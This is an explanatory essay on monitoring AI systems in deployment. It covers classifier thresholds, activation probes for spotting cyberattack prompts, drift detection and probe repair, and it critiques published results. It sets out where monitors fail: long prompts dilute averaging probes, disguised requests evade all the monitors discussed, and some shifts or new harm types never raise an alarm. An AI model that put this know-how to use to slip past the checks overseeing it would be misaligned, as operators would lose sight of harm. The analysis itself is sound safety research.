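*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast from a few tasks. It randomly splits each set of training tasks into a small set for fitting and a large one that stands in for deployment, so both come from the same distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how likely a random prompt is to cause severe misbehaviour, using only the model's outputs. Its estimate requires an explicit reference distribution of prompts, and the model's failure rate can be very different on the prompts users send.

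## Safety monitors on live traffic

Once an AI system is in use, its operator can see what users send but usually doesn't know which conversations are harmful. A monitor scores every conversation and flags those above a threshold for the operator to block or review. The monitor's *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless conversations it flags, and its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful ones it flags.

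### How a threshold drifts

An operator can aim for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% by scoring 10,000 harmless source conversations and setting the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. Because only ten conversations score above the threshold, the true rate will typically be off by about a third of the target. With a million conversations, the typical error is about 3% of the target.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can change even if the monitor ranks conversations as well as before. Suppose harmless and harmful scores both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, with means of 0 and 3 respectively. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 75%, and the AUC is 0.983. If a change in the product adds 0.3 to every score, the AUC stays the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to 2.1% and the sensitivity to 83%. With a million harmless conversations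 a day, reviewers would get 21,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

A change in the mix of harmless traffic has a similar effect. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, scored benign prompts from five sources with a safety classifier fine-tuned from DeBERTa, a small language model. The classifier rated 62% of the creative-writing prompts unsafe. If creative writing grew from 1% to 5% of an operator's traffic, those prompts would add about 2.5 percentage points to the share flagged, even though the classifier would score each prompt as before.

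The operator could keep the workload constant by moving the threshold until the monitor again flags 1% of traffic, but this would hide a real rise in harm. If harmful conversations grew to 2% of traffic, a monitor that flags only 1% would miss at least half of them.

### Probes for Gemini

In their tests of cyberattack monitors, Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. They gave by far the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, because attacks are rare. They also deliberately made the test data different from the validation data. For example, the ordinary prompts were about coding in the test set and about other subjects in the validation set.

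Each probe computes scores from the activations at each token and combines them into one score for the prompt. The probes differ mainly in how they do this:

- The linear mean probe averages a linear score over all tokens.
- The linear moving-average probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, and takes its highest value.
- The attention probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token.
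- The MultiMax probe has several scoring functions, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up the results.
- The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten consecutive tokens, and takes the highest.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column is the weighted error over all nine test sets, including some not shown here.

| Classifier | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long coding prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Weighted error |
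|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 6.18 |
| Linear moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.64 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 2.38 |
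| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 2.21 |

Averaging fails on long prompts because a short attack hardly changes the average over 900,000 tokens. Taking the maximum causes more false alarms on long prompts, since every additional harmless token is another chance of one. If tokens were independent, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 1% on prompts of 10,000 tokens would have a rate of about 60% on prompts of 900,000 tokens. Real tokens aren't independent, but the false-alarm rate of one version of MultiMax still rose from 1.12% on short prompts to 82.14% on long ones. The rolling probe is a compromise because it averages over windows, and a single odd token usually can't raise a window's average by much.

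Replacing the linear mean with attention, which is more flexible, reduced the misses on short attacks, but the attention probe still missed 88% of the long ones. The rolling probe did much better without training on any long prompts, because its design assumes that a few suspicious tokens matter as much in a long prompt as in a short one, which happens to be true here. Training the attention probe on long prompts solved the length problem without that assumption but cost 22 times as much.

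Simple monitors can outperform flexible ones on familiar data too. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained probes to predict when a safety classifier's verdict is wrong. With the same training procedure, linear probes had a higher average AUC than small neural networks and boosted trees for each of the three safety classifiers tested. The probes had 4,096 or 5,120 input features, so even a linear probe had thousands of weights to fit.

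Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This typically lowered test error by 0.3 percentage points compared with the median version, much less than the 3.9-point gap between the best architecture and the linear mean probe. When they resampled these training runs, the rolling probe reliably beat both linear probes. It beat a probe design discovered by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search system, only 51% of the time, so the data don't show which of those two is better.

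That resampling measures randomness in training, not the uncertainty from small test sets. All the published false-alarm rates on harmless multi-turn conversations about security are multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 of them. The rolling probe's rate of 11.5% would then be seven false alarms, with a standard error of about four percentage points.

According to the paper's text, a variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language-model classifiers, but the variant's published weighted error is 2.50%, higher than the errors of both Flash and Pro. The stated weight for missed attacks is 5, but the published errors match a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the variant and 4.1% for Pro, so the variant would beat Pro but not Flash.

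Probes are still attractive because running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. An operator can use the probe for clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone. However, they chose the best operating points using the test data, and most of the confidence intervals overlap. Users who disguise harmful requests cause a further shift that none of the monitors in this section handles reliably.

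### When validation misleads

Validation results can differ greatly from test results, as they did in a safety task at PAN 2026, an academic competition in text analysis. Entrants had to decide whether an AI system's written reasoning was safe, given the user's query. The training examples were in a single language and averaged 40 to 56 reasoning steps, whereas the test examples were in more than 15 languages and averaged five steps.

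*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports macro F1 scores for several approaches. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are found, and macro F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. Random guessing scores 0.5 if the classes are balanced.

| Approach | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a fine-tuned multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
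| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Hand-built rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Boosted trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |
| Language model judges the query, rules look for refusals | – | 0.640 |

The simpler logistic regression's performance fell less than the fine-tuned language model's, but the purely hand-built rule also collapsed. The approach that did well combined hand-built rules with a language model. Claude Sonnet judged whether the query was harmful, and over 100 text patterns in 22 languages checked for a refusal. The system classified the reasoning as safe if the query was harmless or the patterns matched a refusal. This may have worked because a refusal means much the same in a short Spanish text as in a long English one. There is no validation score for this approach, so it is unclear how much its performance fell under the shift.

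Validation scores were much higher than test scores for all four approaches that have both, but they were still some guide to which approach would do better. The correlation between the two sets of scores in the table is about +0.84, and XLM-RoBERTa, the best model in validation, came second in the test. These results contradict Condrey's claims that the scores were inversely related and that the best model in validation was the worst in the test.

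### Counting harm with an imperfect monitor

Operators also use monitors to estimate how common harm is. The share of conversations that a monitor flags is a poor estimate, because most flags on a rare harm are false alarms. If $\pi$ is the true share of harmful conversations, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the monitor flags a share

$$r=s\pi+f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the corrected estimate, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

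$$\hat\pi=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 0.1% of conversations are harmful. The monitor then flags 1.089% of traffic, and correcting for the two error rates recovers the true 0.1%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1.2% without the operator noticing, the monitor flags 1.289%, and the operator, still assuming 1%, estimates that 0.32% of conversations are harmful. The estimate has tripled although the true share is still 0.1%. If the false-alarm rate instead fell to 0.8%, the estimate would be −0.12%.

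A larger sample doesn't reduce this error, because it is bias. With a million conversations, the estimate's standard error is only 0.012 percentage points, while the drift moves the estimate by 0.22 points. A change in sensitivity affects the estimate much less. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the estimate would be 0.089% instead of 0.1%.

Even without drift, the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate very precisely. An estimate from 10,000 harmless conversations has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which makes the error in the corrected prevalence estimate about as large as the prevalence itself. Reducing that error to 0.02 percentage points takes about 310,000 harmless conversations.

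Labeling a sample of the flagged conversations usually takes less work. After the drift, 7% of flags are genuine, so a reviewer who labels 1,000 random flags would find about 70 harmful conversations. Together with the flag rate, this implies that genuine flags make up 0.09% of traffic. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated harm rate of 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.012 percentage points. This method doesn't require the false-alarm rate, but the operator still needs to know the sensitivity, which can't be estimated from flagged conversations alone because they exclude the harm that the monitor misses.

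### Estimating accuracy without labels

If nobody labels the traffic, an operator can try to estimate accuracy from the monitor's own probabilities. A monitor that gives a conversation a 0.3 probability of harm and calls it harmless has a 0.7 confidence in that verdict. The average confidence over all verdicts is an estimate of accuracy. Writing $c$ for the confidence, the justification is one line:

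$$E[c]=E\big[P(\text{correct}\mid c)\big]=P(\text{correct})$$

The first equality holds only if the confidences are calibrated on the data being averaged. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, average confidence is an unbiased estimate of the true accuracy and approaches it as the sample grows.

In the earlier example, two groups of conversations both score 0.3, but their true rates of harm are 0.1 and 0.5. The monitor calls them all harmless, with an average confidence of 0.7. This matches its accuracy when the groups are equally common. When the second group makes up 90% of traffic, accuracy falls to 0.54 but average confidence stays at 0.7. With 2,000 conversations, a 95% interval for accuracy based on these confidences would be about 0.68 to 0.72, which excludes the true value because the interval allows only for random sampling.

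Operators usually care more about how much harm a monitor missed than about its overall accuracy. The same method can estimate the number of missed cases by adding up the predicted probabilities of harm for all unflagged conversations. But that sum depends on the calibration of very small probabilities. If a million unflagged conversations have an average predicted probability of 0.01%, the estimate is 100 missed cases. If the true rate is 0.03%, there are 300, even though the predictions are off by only 0.02 percentage points on average.

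*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) corrects the estimate by fitting a recalibration map with importance weights. In the two-group example, this raises the 0.3 to 0.46, so the estimated accuracy becomes 0.54, the correct value. The paper also proves that the error in estimated accuracy can't exceed the average calibration error on the target data.

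They tested this on American census data, using 959 combinations of dataset and model. For each batch of 2,000 cases, they compared the estimated accuracy with the accuracy measured from the labels. The table gives the average error, in units of the random variation between batches.

| Estimate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing has changed | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Probabilities calibrated on source data | 1.08 | 1.03 |
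| Weighted average of source results | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Probabilities calibrated with importance weights | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Even someone who knew the true accuracy would have an average error of about 0.8, because measured accuracy varies randomly from batch to batch. The weighted method removed most of the avoidable error, though it improved only slightly on ordinary calibration. Białek and colleagues warn that it works best with few features, but a probe has thousands. It also fails under conditional shift and for inputs outside the support of the source distribution.

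*Disagreement-based detection* gives an alarm instead of an accuracy estimate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe a version called D3M. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier whose last layer gives a probability distribution over outputs instead of a single output for each case. Sampling from this distribution produces alternative sets of predictions, all plausible given the source data.
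2. Take a random batch of held-out source cases, draw many alternative sets of predictions, and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the classifier's main predictions. Repeat for many batches.
3. Do the same for each batch of live data, and raise an alarm if its highest disagreement rate exceeds, say, 95% of those recorded for source batches.

The method assumes that plausible classifiers disagree most on inputs whose labels the source data don't determine, and that the main classifier often errs on these inputs. A shift towards easy inputs would not raise disagreement, so it shouldn't cause an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues report low false-alarm rates and competitive detection in tests on medical records and images, but none of their datasets contains conversations with a language model. The method can also miss errors that all the alternative classifiers share, which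 is a real risk because they use the same features and differ only in the last layer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an operator who checks one batch a day should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

### What unlabelled traffic can't show

No method that uses only unlabelled traffic can detect a pure conditional shift. Suppose researchers discover that a common configuration command can disable a hospital's backup system. Requests for that command were harmless last month, but some are now dangerous. If users keep sending the same requests in the same proportions, the distributions of inputs, activations and scores do not change. Any statistic computed from them will look normal, even though the monitor's sensitivity has fallen. Białek and colleagues note that estimating performance without labels requires some assumption about the shift.

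Rare new harms are also very hard to detect in the distribution of scores. If a new type of conversation makes up 0.1% of traffic, it can change the share of scores below any given value by at most 0.1 percentage points. In a window of 100 conversations, random variation alone changes these shares by several points.

Random audits can detect both kinds of change, but slowly. An operator who labels 3,000 random unflagged conversations and finds no harm can be 95% confident that the monitor misses harm in fewer than about one unflagged conversation in 1,000.

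### Detecting drift and reweighting

Leong's system compares the last 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a fixed set of reference scores. It uses the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, the largest gap between the shares of the two sets that lie below any given score. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the system on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of these maxima.

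The main test used four classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, in 800 runs. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to a different set, such as paraphrased harmful prompts. The system raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of runs, and with a window of 100 it took an average of 40 prompts to do so. The other runs all failed because of false alarms, either before the switch or on a matching harmless stream.

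The change in these tests was easier to detect because the traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in a single step. In simulations where only part of the traffic changed, the new prompts had to make up 20% of it for the system to detect the change at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4%, but took about 930 prompts.

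Ordinary variety in harmless traffic was a bigger problem. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mix of chat, code, creative writing and other sources, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed traffic varied between runs, reaching 100% in one and staying near 6% in another.

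After an alarm, the system uses weighted conformal prediction to adapt, which should make its prediction sets contain the true label 90% of the time. The table shows how often the sets contained the true label for paraphrased harmful prompts. Text-Moderation, like the DeBERTa classifier, is a small fine-tuned model.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted | Effective sample size, out of 300 |
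|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

Adaptation failed almost completely for three of the four. The classifier that estimates the weights could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly, because each input had hundreds or thousands of features. It therefore gave every calibration case a weight near zero, and the system raised all of these weights to the minimum of 0.1. The equal weights changed almost nothing but gave the highest possible effective sample size, as in Afrin and Shihab's tests of language-model judges.

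Leong found that reducing the features to the 32 directions with the most variation partly solved the problem. On prompts from public jailbreak collections, this raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 directions, both failed again.

The improvement may be less useful than it looks. All the calibration cases were harmless and all the shifted ones harmful, so this was not a covariate shift that importance weights could properly correct. The system also abstains when a prediction set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", and such a set always includes the right answer. Leong didn't measure how often this happened, so the higher coverage may have come largely from abstaining more.

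### Correcting and repairing a classifier

Sandoval and Topcu's system, Regime-Conditional Verification, also corrects the classifier's verdicts. A wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless, so the system has a separate linear probe for each verdict. Each probe is trained on the classifier's activations to estimate the probability that the verdict violates the operator's written policy. If that probability exceeds one half, the system reverses the verdict.

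A language model, GPT-5-Nano, provided the policy labels for training and testing. Agreement with these labels rose for all three classifiers on both datasets, with the largest rise, from 78.7% to 92.0%, for a classifier called Beaver. The system caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. It also blocked more harmless items in three of the six pairings of classifier and dataset. In one case, agreement with human annotators fell from 98.7% to 95.7%, because the probes shift the classifier's outputs towards GPT-5-Nano's labels even where humans disagree with them.

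To detect drift, the system counts how often the probes flag a verdict as likely to be wrong, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu tested this by gradually adding a type of harm left out of the probes' training, until it made up 30% of the traffic. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs. In the median run, it did so when the new type made up 11.5% of traffic, by which point about 420 items of that type would have arrived. On traffic without drift, it raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later, at 13.4%, but with no false alarms. The probes' advantage as drift detectors is therefore doubtful.

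These counts depend on the probes' calibration, which drift can spoil, so an alarm is a reason to collect labels rather than a measurement of accuracy. The operator labels 300 recent items, refits the probes on them, and tests the refitted probes on another 300. The probes pass if, compared with before the drift, the share of harmful items caught has fallen by no more than five percentage points and the share of harmless items blocked has risen by no more than five. If they fail, the operator can label up to 900 more items before resorting to fine-tuning the classifier itself.

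The refitted probes passed in 79 of the 100 runs, using a median of 600 labels. But only 44 of the 79 caught a larger share of harm than the old probes, and the median gain was 1.4 points, well within the measurement error of three to seven points. In many runs, the old probes had probably lost little accuracy when the alarm sounded. Sandoval and Topcu tried fine-tuning in only one run, where it helped the system pass. The original classifier with refitted probes also passed on a larger test set, so the small number of test items may have caused the earlier failure.

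In a further test, they added new types of harm one after another, updating the reference traffic after each successful repair. In two of the five sequences, the last type added never triggered an alarm. By then, the reference traffic already contained several earlier types. Without an alarm, the operator collects no labels and cannot tell whether the monitor is missing harm.
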